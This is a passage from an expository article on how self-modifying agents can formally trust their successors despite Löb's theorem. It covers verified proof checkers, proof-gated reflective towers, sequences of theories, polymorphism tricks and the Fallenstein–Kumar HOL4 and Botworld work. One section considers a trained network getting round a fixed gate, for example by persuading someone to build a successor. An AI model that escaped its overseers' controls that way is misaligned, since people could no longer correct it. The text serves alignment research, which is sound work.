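The verification revealed two small bugs in the kernel, although its authors had meant it to be obviously correct and many careful people had read it. Davis and Myreen saw no way to use either bug to prove a false statement.

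The proof still requires trusting HOL4, the definitions of truth and of the processor, the hardware, the operating system, and a small unverified program that starts Jitawa. HOL4 cannot fully prove its own soundness, and Fallenstein and Kumar, whose HOL4 library a later section covers, needed an assumption about very large infinite sets. Still, the proof is much better evidence for Level 1 than a reading of its code, and all ten upgrades benefit from it.

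### A language that changes its own rules

Every new checker in Milawa has to accept the same theorems as the original. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026), by contrast, lets upgrades introduce new behaviour. The paper is about computational reflection, a program's ability to inspect and modify itself. Some experimental languages implement this as a tower of interpreters, in which an interpreter at level 1 runs the user's program at level 0, another at level 2 runs the first interpreter, and so on. The program can change the interpreter that runs it.

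Such changes make programs very hard to reason about. Programmers normally assume they can swap an expression for an equivalent one, but the swap may change what the program does if other code can inspect the expression or redefine how it runs. Amin cites a result by Mitchell Wand that, in one such setting, two expressions are always interchangeable only if they are identical except for the names of their variables.

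Amin's remedy is a gate between each level and the next. A person, a search program or a language model can propose a change, but the change must come with a proof, so nobody needs to trust the proposer, as with the suggester-verifier agents of the previous section. In the main example, the proof is in Lean and must show that the change is a conservative extension, meaning that wherever the original rule gives a result, the new rule gives the same one.

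The rule determines what happens when a program applies a function to its inputs. In Lisp notation the function comes first, so (+ 1 2) is 3. The expression (2 3 4) has no value, because 2 is not a function. Suppose someone proposes that a number in first place should mean multiplication. If the first item is a number, the new rule multiplies it by the others. Otherwise, it passes the whole call to the old rule.

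The proof has two cases. When the first item is a number, the old rule gave no result, so there is nothing to preserve. Otherwise the new rule applies the old one, so the result is the same. The gate accepts the change, after which (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 and (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3.

A rule that doubles every numerical result would make (+ 1 2) evaluate to 6, so the change is not a conservative extension, no proof exists, and the gate rejects it. *lean-emerald*, a smaller version of the tower on Amin's GitHub account, includes a test with a gate that accepts every change. With both changes installed, (2 3 4) evaluates to 48 and (+ 1 2) to 6.

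The smaller version also shows how a running program can depend on a Lean proof. Lean checks the proof beforehand and packages it with the exact change in an approval record. When a program tries to make a change, the gate looks for a matching record. If the gate's list of records is empty, it refuses even the multiplication rule. Another Lean theorem extends the guarantee from single calls to whole programs. If a program without side effects produced a value in the original tower, it produces the same value after any series of approved changes.

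Under this definition, an upgrade must preserve successful results but may change what happens where the original rule gave an error. If a programmer had relied on (2 3 4) causing an error, perhaps to stop the beacon guard from acting on a malformed command, a conservative extension could remove that safeguard. The definition also compares every change with the original rule, so it does not protect behaviour that earlier upgrades added. A later change could make (2 3 4) mean 9, by adding the numbers, and still count as a conservative extension. Whether preserving old programs' results is the right standard depends on what those programs are for.

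### Changing the gate from one level up

Each gate in Amin's tower applies a policy, the condition that a change has to meet. The policy is stored at the level just above the gate, and programs can change it too. A proposal to replace the policy of the gate between levels 0 and 1 has to pass the gate between levels 1 and 2, which applies a policy stored at level 2, so no gate checks changes to its own policy.

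The arrangement is only as safe as the higher policy. If the gate between levels 1 and 2 accepted every new policy, a program could install an "accept everything" policy below it and then add the doubling rule. To prevent this, the higher policy could require a proof that the new lower policy still admits only conservative extensions. But programs can change the higher policy too, from one level further up. According to *lean-grey*, another project on the same account, the tower of levels in Black, the language that inspired it, is infinite.

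Amin describes the proof-checking kernel as independent of the tower, so a program inside the tower can change what has to be proved but not what counts as a proof. The smaller version also fixes the gate for the whole run, and its main theorems concern changes made under one gate. Amin's open questions include the theory of repeated reflection and which systems and gates are incompatible in principle.

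### What a fixed standard excludes

Suppose someone proposes a new checker for Milawa that accepts one extra axiom, "Milawa's logic is consistent". The HOL4 proof gives excellent reason to believe this axiom. But the fidelity claim would require a Level 1 proof of the axiom, and by Gödel's second theorem no such proof exists if the logic is consistent. The kernel will therefore reject the upgrade, however good the outside evidence is.

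Level 11 can therefore prove only what Level 1 could prove with unlimited time and memory. Harrison describes how Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied the other kind of growth, in which each step produces a stronger theory by adding a statement of trust in the current axioms. A fidelity claim cannot justify any of those steps. Amin's example adds new behaviour, but it too must meet a standard that the original rule sets.

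So in the beacon example, A could adopt B's faster verifier if A's designers had given it a switch command like Milawa's. The new verifier would approve only actions that the old one could have approved, given the right proof. A could not adopt a successor whose theory included a newly discovered fact about how beacons burn, even if the fact were true and useful.

### Is a fixed trusted level enough?

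One response to the Löbian obstacle is to accept it, fix a small part of the system permanently, and let everything else improve under that part's control. A reader suggested something similar to Demski in an online discussion of research on tiling. The reader thought the obstacle mattered for an AI that rewrites itself completely on the way to superintelligence, but that it made the work considerably harder. The reader suggested it might be easier to assume a fixed top level in the learning algorithm, provided the AI below it could still become very powerful.

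Demski replied that he had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, though not because he thought a fixed level was enough. He expected results about probabilities to be strong enough, with solutions that looked less suspicious. He also thought it better to prove safety properties of the whole system, and to show that they carry over to successors, than to prove every action safe. He asked how anyone could be confident that a system with an unknown algorithm was not fully self-improving, since it might contain inner agents with their own views about self-improvement. He added that knowing what training would eventually converge to would not help, because interesting systems would take too long to converge.

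The reader answered that good guarantees for the whole system would have to show that its parts were too well contained to do this, but agreed that the problem was very hard. Neither offered a proof, and the disagreement was partly about what a fixed level requires. The designers have to leave one part of the code alone, and every change that matters has to go through that part.

Milawa meets this condition by design. The kernel announces theorems with Jitawa's print function, which is not available in Milawa's logic, so a checker that a user installs cannot print a false announcement of its own. Davis and Myreen could prove this because they had the complete source code and a precise description of the language. Nobody has a comparable description of what goes on inside a large trained network. A gate around such a network could still control which changes reach its stored code, but the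 network might have other ways to bring about a successor, such as persuading someone to build one.

So a fixed trusted level seems enough for upgrading a well-understood component when the designers can state in advance what it must preserve. For a general agent, they would also need a standard that covers everything the agent might do, and they would have to get it right the first time. Even Milawa's designers did not quite get everything right the first time. The two bugs in its kernel were in parts that the switch command cannot replace, so Davis and Myreen had to fix them from outside.

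## Weaker trust principles that avoid the contradiction

Some successors will not fit a standard that A's designers fixed in advance. To approve one, A still needs some form of line 5 in the argument from shared rules, the principle that if T proves an action safe, the action is safe. Löb's theorem rules this out as a general principle when it is stated in T, refers to T's own proofs, and concludes exactly what was proved. Logicians have therefore tried applying the principle to a different theory's proofs, drawing a slightly weaker conclusion, or replacing proof with some other notion of belief. Most of these repairs let A hand over control to B, but each has a drawback.

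### Trusting a weaker theory

Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard theory of sets. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the reflection schema for T₀, under which whatever T₀ proves is true. Let T₂ be T₁ plus the reflection schema for T₁, and so on. Write □ₙφ for "Tₙ proves φ".

Suppose A uses T₁₀₀ and B uses T₉₉. From B's code, A can show that B takes either the default or an action a for which □₉₉S(a). T₁₀₀ contains the axiom □₉₉S(a) → S(a), so A can conclude that B takes only safe actions, and can hand over control. Löb's theorem can't be used to derive "destroying the beacon is safe" in T₁₀₀, because that would require the corresponding axiom about □₁₀₀, which first appears in T₁₀₁.

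The theories are as believable as ZFC. If everything Tₙ proves is true, then so are the axioms that Tₙ₊₁ adds, and so are all of Tₙ₊₁'s theorems. Fallenstein and Soares note that one can prove every Tₙ consistent by assuming ZFC and the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the usual operations on smaller sets never reach it.

However, the chain ends after at most 100 handovers. B can approve a successor that uses T₉₈, and so on down to an agent that uses T₀, which can approve nobody by this argument. Each theory is also strictly weaker than the one before. T₁₀₀ proves that T₉₉ is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem T₉₉ cannot prove this, so A can prove some true sentences that B never will, however fast B is. Keeping the same code doesn't help, because A cannot justify running for another day with T₁₀₀ either. It would have to switch to T₉₉,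 and the hundred steps could run out without anyone building a better agent.

Turing and Feferman studied sequences that start from a theory such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, and continue upwards past all the finite stages. T_ω collects everything in T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and the process then starts again from T_ω. Fallenstein and Kumar report that sequences of this kind prove every true sentence of arithmetic, though only in a rather technical sense. Starting higher up gives A more freedom, but its chain of successors must still end, because the stages are ordinal numbers and no sequence of ordinals goes down for ever. For example, an agent using T_ω could approve a successor using Tₙ for any n it chose, say a trillion, but that choice would fix the length of the chain.

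A machine has checked one step of such a sequence in a very simple setting. *climber*, another of Amin's Lean projects, adds an axiom schema to a theory only when given a Lean proof that all the schema's instances are true. The base theory is a small propositional logic with a symbol for its own provability. Adding the reflection schema for the base theory gives an extended theory that proves the base theory consistent, and a separate Lean proof shows that the base theory cannot prove this itself. The second result is much shallower than Gödel's theorem, because the base theory has no rules about the provability symbol and so can prove almost nothing about it. The project also moves upwards to stronger theories, and Lean checks each addition from outside the sequence, whereas A has no outside checker unless its designers provide one.

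### The button that nobody presses

An infinite sequence of theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on would remove the limit on handovers if each Uₙ proved that everything Uₙ₊₁ proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed such a sequence in their 2013 draft, and it became known as Marcello's Waterfall. Its theories are consistent, but agents that use them are subject to the procrastination paradox.

Agent n uses Uₙ and gets one turn, at step n. On its turn it presses the button unless it has a proof in Uₙ of the sentence

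Wₙ: if agent n waits, someone eventually presses the button.

Agent n can reason in Uₙ as follows, where □ₙ now means "Uₙ proves".

1. If agent n waits, agent n+1 gets a turn. This is part of the set-up.
2. If agent n+1 then waits, □ₙ₊₁Wₙ₊₁. This follows from its code, since it waits only when it has a proof.
3. □ₙ₊₁Wₙ₊₁ → Wₙ₊₁. This is the trust that Uₙ places in Uₙ₊₁.
4. If agent n+1 waits, someone eventually presses the button. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
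5. If agent n+1 does not wait, it presses the button itself.
6. So if agent n waits, someone eventually presses the button. This is Wₙ.

Every agent can use the same proof. If every agent's suggester finds it, all the agents wait and nobody ever presses the button. Yet U₀ can verify that agent 0 waits, and with W₀ it then proves that someone eventually presses the button, which is false.

In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong showing that no construction can avoid this. If each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model is an interpretation of arithmetic that contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, and also extra "numbers" larger than all of these. In such a model, someone does press the button, but at a time labelled with one of the extra numbers,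 and that time never comes in the real world.

The only problem with the finite chain is that the task gets done as late as the chain allows. The agents using T₁₀₀ down to T₁ can all justify waiting, but the agent using T₀ has no weaker theory to trust, so it presses the button.

### An endless chain for some goals

Christiano and Fallenstein found an infinite sequence whose theories prove only true sentences. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes the construction. Each theory proves that the next is consistent, which is much less than proving it sound. Let ψ(n) mean "n is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC". Then define

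Cₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Cₙ₊₁ is consistent)

The definition of each theory refers to the next, which the diagonal lemma permits. For any particular n, PA can decode n and check whether it encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, no n encodes such a proof, so PA proves ψ(n) for each n, and Cₙ proves that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent. PA cannot prove the single statement that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would prove that ZFC is consistent.

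The argument that C₀ is consistent starts by supposing, inside ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a first n for which ψ(n) fails. The extra axiom of Cₙ has a false condition, so Cₙ proves no more than PA. This makes Cₙ₋₁ equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent", Cₙ₋₂ equivalent to PA plus "Cₙ₋₁ is consistent", and so on back to C₀. ZFC can prove all these theories consistent. It therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, C₀ is consistent, or equivalently that if C₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

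If C₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction and thereby prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC would be inconsistent. So C₀ is consistent if ZFC is. The later theories are then consistent too, because if Cₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Cₙ could prove that it was. Cₙ also proves that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Cₙ would itself be inconsistent. Since all the theories are consistent, the axioms asserting their consistency are true.

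Consistency is enough for A if its goal is a claim about every time t, such as "at every time t, the beacon is standing", and any particular t can be checked by a finite computation. If the claim is false, it fails at some particular time, and PA can prove this by carrying out the computation. So if Cₙ₊₁ proved the false claim, it would also prove the claim's negation and be inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in Cₙ, which also proves that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent. Cₙ therefore proves that if Cₙ₊₁ proves that the beacon always stands, then it does. A can use C₀ and approve B, which uses C₁, B can approve a successor that uses C₂, and so on without end.

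"Someone eventually presses the button" does not have this form, since no finite computation could refute it. The agents therefore cannot use line 3 of the derivation to justify waiting. But this repair also does not help an agent with such a goal trust its successors.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that add up rewards over time and discount later ones. Such an agent needs to prove that an action's total reward is at least the default's. This is true exactly when, for every pair of times T and T′, the action's reward up to T plus the most it could still earn afterwards is at least the default's reward up to T′. If all the numbers are rational and computable, a finite calculation can check each pair. Discounting also means that delay reduces the value of a reward, which the agent with the button didn't have to consider.

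Each theory in the sequence still proves less than the one before, but Fallenstein shows that beyond some point they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of logical strength. This is because an ordinal can decrease only finitely many times.

### One theory and a changing number

In parametric polymorphism, another proposal from the 2013 draft, every generation uses the same theory. Call it K. It consists of arithmetic, a description of the agents and the beacon, and a symbol κ for a natural number that no axiom specifies. For every formula φ(κ), which may also mention actions, K has the axiom

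κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ−1))

where □ means "K proves". So a proof that something holds for κ allows only the conclusion that it holds for κ−1.

We can show that K is consistent by trying values of κ. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, so if the rest of K's axioms are true, every theorem of K is true for κ = 0. If κ is 1, the new axioms mean that whatever K proves about κ holds for 0, which we have just shown. All of K's axioms, and therefore its theorems, are then true for κ = 1 as well. The same argument applies to 2, 3 and every later number.

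If K could prove κ > 0, the new axiom would reduce to the ordinary □φ → φ for every sentence φ that does not mention κ, and K would be inconsistent by Löb's theorem. K cannot prove κ > 0, because all its theorems hold for κ = 0. Adding κ > 0 as an axiom would bring the contradiction back, even though it looks harmless.

For a handover, suppose that the agent in charge acts once at each step, and that its default is to shut down and leave the beacon alone. Let Sₜ(a, k) mean "if the agent in charge at step t takes action a, the beacon survives through step t + k". An agent may take a at step t only if it has a proof in K of Sₜ(a, κ). At step 0, A considers the action h, which puts B in charge from step 1. It reasons in K:

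1. If A takes h, the beacon survives step 0. This is a premise about the handover itself. If κ = 0, it is all that S₀(h, κ) requires.
2. If κ > 0, B acts at step 1 and takes either the default or an action b for which □S₁(b, κ). This follows from B's code.
3. □S₁(b, κ) → S₁(b, κ−1). This is the axiom about κ.
4. So the beacon survives through step 1 + (κ−1), which is step κ. If B takes the default, the beacon survives anyway.
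5. So if A takes h, the beacon survives through step κ. This is S₀(h, κ).

A now has the proof its rule requires. A can rely on B's conclusion for one step fewer than B proved, but B starts one step later, and the two differences cancel. B uses the same theory and can give the same argument for its own successor at step 1, starting again from κ.

Inside K, the guarantee covers only κ steps. Someone outside K who accepts the argument for its consistency knows that its theorems hold for every value of κ, and can conclude that the beacon survives forever.

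Under this rule, the procrastinating agent presses the button. To wait at step t, it would have to prove that someone will press the button by step t + κ. If κ is positive, the old argument for waiting still works, but if κ is 0, someone must press the button now. A proof in K has to cover both cases, so no such proof exists.

### Safety from a supply of large cardinals

The HOL4 project, covered in the next section, uses a version called model polymorphism, in which the number counts infinite cardinals. A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true, and whatever the theory proves is true in every model. If A knows of a model in which "the beacon survives" has its ordinary meaning, A can conclude from a proof of that sentence that the beacon will survive. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove that it has a model, so A needs an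 extra assumption. For higher-order logic (HOL), the logic of HOL4, it is enough to assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists.

Fallenstein and Kumar write LCA t for the assumption that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals nested one inside another, and Safe t v for "system v, and any updated versions it permits, behave safely for t updates". Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace any part of itself, including the part that decides on replacements. Before installing version v, it demands a proof in HOL that

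for every t, LCA t → Safe t v

The reflection principle says that if such a proof exists, then

for every t, LCA (t+1) → Safe t v

The largest of t + 1 nested cardinals provides a model of HOL that still contains the other t. The proof's conclusion and its condition, LCA t, are both true in this model, so Safe t v is too. Fallenstein and Kumar ensure that Safe means the same inside the model as outside, so v really is safe for t updates. The construction may use a different model for each t, which gave the method its name.

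Suppose A is the first version. Its designers have to verify in the ordinary way that A behaves safely before any update, which is the case t = 0. To show that A is safe for t + 1 updates, they need to show that any version B it accepts will be safe for the remaining t. B comes with the required proof, so by the reflection principle, LCA (t+1) is enough to show this. As with κ, the update uses up the extra cardinal. B can use the same argument for its own replacement, and every version can keep the same logic.

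To get a guarantee for any number of updates, the designers have to accept LCA t for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar show that this would follow from a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption but a fairly common one in set theory. They also say that a strongly inaccessible cardinal is more than a model of HOL needs. It is still odd for the safety of a file to depend on assumptions about enormous infinite sets. Those assumptions come from reasoning about all of HOL at once.

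### Copies, notebooks and the present moment

By 2015 these methods had solved the two original test problems, but nobody seemed satisfied. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* (Demski, 2015) collected the reasons from a MIRI workshop. In one example, an agent facing a hard decision sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, settle on an action. The agent can prove that its copy takes only provably safe actions, so it could save a lot of work by taking the same action. But in K, the agent can conclude only S₀(a, κ−1) from the copy's proof of S₀(a, κ). This is one step less than its rule requires, and no time has passed to make up the difference. An agent using parametric or model polymorphism can therefore trust a copy about later decisions but not about what to do now.

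A reader doubted that agents should imitate at all. If a reliable predictor told an agent that it was about to take a certain action, the agent might conclude that the action was safe and take it, whatever it was. Demski replied by adding the condition that the copy had decided by itself. That seems right, because the agent needs some assurance that somebody checked the action.

Memory raises a similar difficulty. Suppose A proves a hard theorem φ, writes it in a notebook, and reads it again a week later. A knows that it must have proved φ, which gives □φ, but cannot infer φ from □φ. Weaver suggested letting A act on □φ, □□φ and so on as if they were φ, without believing that they imply φ. This helps with the notebook, but as Demski points out, it doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle. A would know that B had a proof of safety with some number of boxes in front, but could not prove what the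 number was.

An agent may also want to shut itself down because it cannot prove that it will be safe in future. Agents in an infinite descending sequence avoid this by rewriting themselves to use the next theory whenever they examine their own code. Model polymorphism lets an agent keep its code. Yudkowsky objected that such an agent passes this test only technically, since it trusts its later self only because that self is later.

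### Changing what belief means

Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* uses knowledge and belief rather than proof. Here Kφ means "the agent knows φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes φ", so K and B no longer stand for a theory and a successor. Standard logics often include positive introspection, which says that an agent that knows φ knows that it knows φ. This corresponds to line 7 in the proof of Löb's theorem. They may also include negative introspection, which says that an agent that does not know φ knows that it does not know φ. Ahrenbach drops both principles, for belief as well as knowledge.

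The new logic keeps the other usual assumptions about knowledge and belief. The agent believes whatever it knows, and its beliefs do not contradict each other. It knows every theorem of the logic and can combine what it knows. Ahrenbach adds an axiom called Reasonable Belief, which says that an agent that believes φ does not also believe that it doesn't know φ. A weaker alternative, Supported Belief, says only that such an agent does not know that it doesn't know φ. A stronger condition, that the agent must believe that it knows φ, would bring back positive introspection for belief. Ahrenbach gives a small model in which Löb's theorem for belief fails, so the theorem does not follow from the axioms.

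This notion of belief does not give A a reason to hand over control. Even if A can prove that its successor believes an action is safe, no axiom lets A conclude that the action is safe. Reasonable Belief implies only that the successor cannot rule out knowing that the action is safe, which is far too weak for an agent that demands a guarantee. An agent might accept some risk and act on the belief anyway, but then it needs a way to estimate the risk, such as the probabilities in a later section.

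Appealing to the successor's knowledge instead leads back to line 5. Whatever the successor knows is true, so if it took only actions it knew to be safe, A could conclude at once that they were safe. But the successor's code checks proofs, so A would have to show that a successor with a proof has knowledge, and therefore that what it has proved is true.

The logic of knowledge also has a more basic problem, a version of what philosophers call the knower paradox. Ahrenbach argues that any logic for human-like agents must allow sentences that refer to themselves. Let M be the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence", so that the logic proves M ↔ ¬KM. Then it also proves each of these lines:

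1. KM → M. Whatever the agent knows is true.
2. M → ¬KM. This is one direction of the equivalence.
3. ¬KM. By lines 1 and 2, KM would imply its own negation.
4. M. This follows from line 3 and the other direction of the equivalence.
5. KM. M is now a theorem, and the agent knows every theorem.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, and the derivation uses no introspection. Giving up introspection therefore blocks Löb's proof, but the knowledge half of the logic is still inconsistent once it includes M. The same derivation fails for belief, because an agent can believe something false. That leaves A with a notion of belief too weak to support the handover. Ahrenbach leaves the question of how agents with these logics would act, including in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, to future research.

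### The repairs compared

The table leaves out the conservative upgrades of the previous section, which avoid line 5 altogether.

| Repair | What A can rely on | Number of generations | Extra assumptions | Machine-checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite descending chain | Everything the next, weaker theory proves | At most 100 handovers from T₁₀₀ | ZFC's theorems are true | One upward step in a toy logic, in *climber* |
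| Marcello's Waterfall | Everything the next theory proves, though some of it is false | Unlimited | None that would make the theories true | Written proof only |
| Consistency-based sequence | Claims that a finite computation could refute if they were false | Unlimited | ZFC is consistent | Written proof only |
| Parametric polymorphism | What the successor proves about κ, but only for κ−1 | Unlimited, with one theory | The other axioms of K are true | Written proof only |
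| Model polymorphism | Safety for t further updates | Unlimited, with one logic | t nested inaccessible cardinals, for every t | The reflection principle, in HOL4 |
| Löb-safe logics | Knowledge, but not belief | None justified so far | No self-referential sentences about knowledge | Written proof only |

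## The attempt to build a self-trusting agent in a proof assistant

Model polymorphism has come closer to running as code than the other repairs. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar, then a PhD student at Cambridge, proved its reflection principle in HOL4 in 2015. They then tried to build a simulated robot that could use the principle to justify rewriting its own program. By 2017 they had finished only parts of the robot, but they knew where the difficulties were and could estimate the remaining work.

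### A copy of the logic inside itself

Proving anything in HOL4 about what HOL proves requires a description of HOL within HOL4. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, supplies one. Fallenstein and Kumar call the described logic inner HOL and the logic they reason in outer HOL. In outer HOL, Suc x is a number, the successor of x. The matching expression in inner HOL is a tree of symbols, with one branch for the name "Suc" and another for the variable "x". In outer HOL, one can take such trees apart and define which arrangements of them count as proofs.

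It also needs a definition of what the trees mean, which Kumar and colleagues gave using sets. Every type in inner HOL stands for a non-empty set, and every term stands for a member of its type's set. A sentence is a term whose type has only two members, True and False. A model assigns meanings to all the defined names so that the axioms are true.

The soundness theorem is that any sentence provable in inner HOL is true in every model. The proof goes through the rules of inference one at a time. For example, the transitivity rule allows x = z to be inferred from x = y and y = z. If both premises are true in a model, then x, y and z all stand for the same thing there, so the conclusion is true too. Kumar and colleagues also covered the rules for defining new types and constants, which Harrison's earlier verification had left out. An agent needs these rules because a phrase like "the beacon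 survives" would depend on many definitions.

HOL can prove its own rules sound without proving itself consistent, so Gödel's second theorem does not rule this out. Soundness does not require that any model exists. If HOL were inconsistent, it would have no models, and every sentence would trivially be true in all of them. As a check on their definitions, Kumar and colleagues proved in HOL that HOL without its axiom of infinity, which guarantees an infinite type, is consistent. Finite sets are enough to make a model of this weaker system.

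### Making the inner words mean what the outer words mean

Suppose inner HOL proves that the beacon survives. The soundness theorem then implies that the tree for "the beacon survives" stands for True in every model. But this result is only about trees and sets, and A cares about the beacon itself. Fallenstein and Kumar connect the two by constructing a particular model in which each inner name stands for a copy of the outer object with the same name.

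A function called to_inner makes the copies by sending each outer object, such as the number 3, to a different set in the model. It doesn't matter which set represents 3, so Fallenstein and Kumar let HOL's choice operator pick one. They treat truth values and functions separately, because the definition of meaning already fixes which sets represent them.

For each outer expression, a program then produces what they call a certificate theorem. For Suc x, the theorem is that the tree for "Suc x" stands for the copy of Suc x. The program works upwards from the ends of the branches:

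1. The name "Suc" stands for the copy of the function Suc.
2. The variable "x" stands for the copy of x.
3. Applying the copy of a function to the copy of an argument gives the copy of the result.
4. So the tree for "Suc x" stands for the copy of Suc x.

A long sentence needs many more steps of the same kind. Line 1 holds only if "Suc" has the right meaning in the model. To ensure this, the program replays the user's definitions in order and adjusts the model after each one. The inner version of each definition is true in the model because the original is true in outer HOL.

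According to MIRI, the most important difficulty that earlier theory had not revealed came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition serve many types. For example, a function that reverses lists works on lists of numbers, lists of truth values, lists of lists, and so on without end. The program cannot fix the meaning of every version, so it fixes only the finitely many that the sentence uses. It also labels each value's copy with its type, because otherwise the copy of a number might be the same set as the copy of a list, and the program could no longer tell two versions of a definition apart.

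With both parts in place, and with □φ now meaning that inner HOL proves φ, the argument for the reflection principle is short:

1. □φ. This is the supposition.
2. The tree for φ is true in every model. This is the soundness theorem.
3. The tree for φ is true in the matching model.
4. The tree for φ is true in the matching model exactly when φ is true. This is the certificate theorem.
5. φ.

This is the step from "B proved the action safe" to "the action is safe" that A needed in the argument from shared rules. The automation is about 1,800 lines of code in the language ML, with about 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. Nobody has to trust the ML code, because HOL4's kernel checks each theorem the code produces.

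The program also works for false sentences. Fallenstein and Kumar give a toy example in which "Safe t v" means that v is not t + 1. Version 0 is safe for every t, because 0 is not the successor of any number. Version 1 is unsafe when t is 0, so the sentence "version 1 is safe for every t" is false. The reflection principle for this sentence is still a theorem, and it amounts to the claim that inner HOL cannot prove the sentence.

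### Why the proof needs an enormous set

The argument assumes that a matching model exists. HOL has an infinite type, and for any two types it has a type of all functions from one to the other, so a model needs a supply of larger and larger infinite sets. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that some type, which they call μ, is large enough to serve as the whole universe of sets. More exactly, they assume that μ is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which means three things:

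- μ is uncountable, so it has more members than there are natural numbers.
- If a set is smaller than μ, the set of all its subsets is also smaller than μ.
- If we join together fewer than μ sets, each smaller than μ, the result is smaller than μ.

Taking sets of subsets or joining smaller sets never reaches μ from below, so all the sets needed to interpret inner HOL fit inside it. The earlier soundness proof had assumed that a suitable universe of sets exists. Fallenstein and Kumar proved in HOL4 that this follows from the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, so readers can judge a standard assumption from set theory instead of one written for the project.

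A cleverer construction might need a smaller set, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem every construction needs some extra assumption. Inner and outer HOL have the same axioms, so without an extra assumption outer HOL would be proving its own consistency.

In the HOL4 program, the model inside μ contains copies of outer HOL's other types, but it cannot contain a copy of μ. The reflection principle therefore covers only sentences that do not mention μ. If a user tries to include "μ is strongly inaccessible" in φ, the program returns a theorem that assumes μ is smaller than itself. The theorem is true but useless, because its assumption never holds.

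### Reflection that a successor can use again

For some self-updating systems, one use of reflection is enough. Fallenstein and Kumar return to their example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. If every update must keep the existing replacement mechanism, including its proof checker, the system can require a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement, and compare the text of the two mechanisms. The designers then need to justify the checker and its logic only once. This is a version of the fixed trusted level that Demski's correspondent suggested.

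If updates may change the replacement mechanism, the proof for a new version must include the step from "proved safe" to "safe". The principle above doesn't allow this, because a proof in inner HOL cannot assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore let the inner proof assume one such cardinal while the outer theorem assumes two, one larger than the other. They repeat this for any number of nested cardinals. Their program shows that t + 1 nested cardinals provide a matching model in which the inner sentence "there are t nested cardinals" is true. This is the model-polymorphism principle of the previous section, and HOL4 has checked it.

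The number that identifies a new version is known only when the update arrives, and the designers would not want to run the program again for each version. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore added a function that writes any number as an inner numeral, so one theorem covers every future version.

Fallenstein and Kumar also suggested using the method to build an extensible version of HOL. Milawa accepts a new checker only with a proof that the original checker could have proved everything the new one accepts. Their version would instead require a proof that everything the new checker accepts is true. This could allow the upgrade that Milawa cannot accept, a checker with the extra axiom that the original logic is consistent. Given a large enough cardinal, outer HOL can prove that axiom true. They left the extensible version and a comparison of the two standards for future work.

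### Robots that can rebuild one another

The 2015 paper contains no agent, and "Safe" in its theorems stands for whatever property a designer cares about. The next project aimed to build an agent. The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* describes the $36,750 grant that supported this work, which was for building toy agents that reason about their own modifications. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in slides of the same title, give two aims: to see whether every detail of the written proposals works out, and to see how hard the proposals are to implement. They considered proofs about AI in general premature, because nobody could yet specify precisely what an AI system should do, but they thought trust between reasoners was one area where formal methods could already help.

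The agents operate in Botworld, a grid that changes step by step according to fixed rules. Robots can inspect, build and destroy other robots. A robot's program is part of this world, so the robot itself or another robot can change it. This makes Botworld a better test than a game in which nothing on the board can alter the player.

The goal was to build a robot that could turn itself into a provably safe robot of the same design. "Safe" might mean that a certain other robot, which plays the role of the beacon, is never destroyed. Kumar and Fallenstein also wanted the robot to be able to raise the minimum utility it had to guarantee.

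The design is the suggester-verifier agent from an earlier section. The program takes a suggester (sug), an observation (obs) and a default command (def), and does the following:

1. Run sug(obs, def) to obtain a command and a proof, (com, prf).
2. If verify(obs, def, com, prf) succeeds, output com.
3. Otherwise, output def.

Suppose the robot's default is to stay where it is. Its suggester looks at the surrounding squares and proposes that the robot replace its own program with a faster one, along with a purported proof that this is no worse than staying put. The verifier needs the observation, the default and the command as well as the proof, because a valid proof about some other command would be irrelevant. If the proof contains a mistake, the robot stays where it is.

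Most of the difficulty lies in the proof that the suggester has to produce. It needs definitions of Botworld and of utility for Botworld games, as well as the machinery of model polymorphism, all in the logic that the robot's verifier can check. The designers reason about the robot in HOL4, and the robot reasons about its successor in its own copy of the logic. The robot's proof also has to describe the successor's logic to justify trusting what the successor will prove, and the definitions at all these levels have to match.

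Kumar and Fallenstein chose CakeML for the robots' programs. CakeML is a programming language with an exact mathematical definition and a compiler that its developers have proved correct in HOL4. This let them state and prove theorems about what a robot's program does. They planned to use Candle, a theorem prover for HOL that runs on CakeML, to check proofs inside a robot.

### How far the robot got

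Kumar and Fallenstein presented their progress at a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017.

| Part | What it is for | State in January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| CakeML, with a verified implementation | Writing the robots' programs | Available |
| Translation from HOL to CakeML | Turning definitions in the logic into programs, with a proof that they match | Available |
| Translation from HOL4 to Candle | Putting the designers' statements into the robot's logic | Available |
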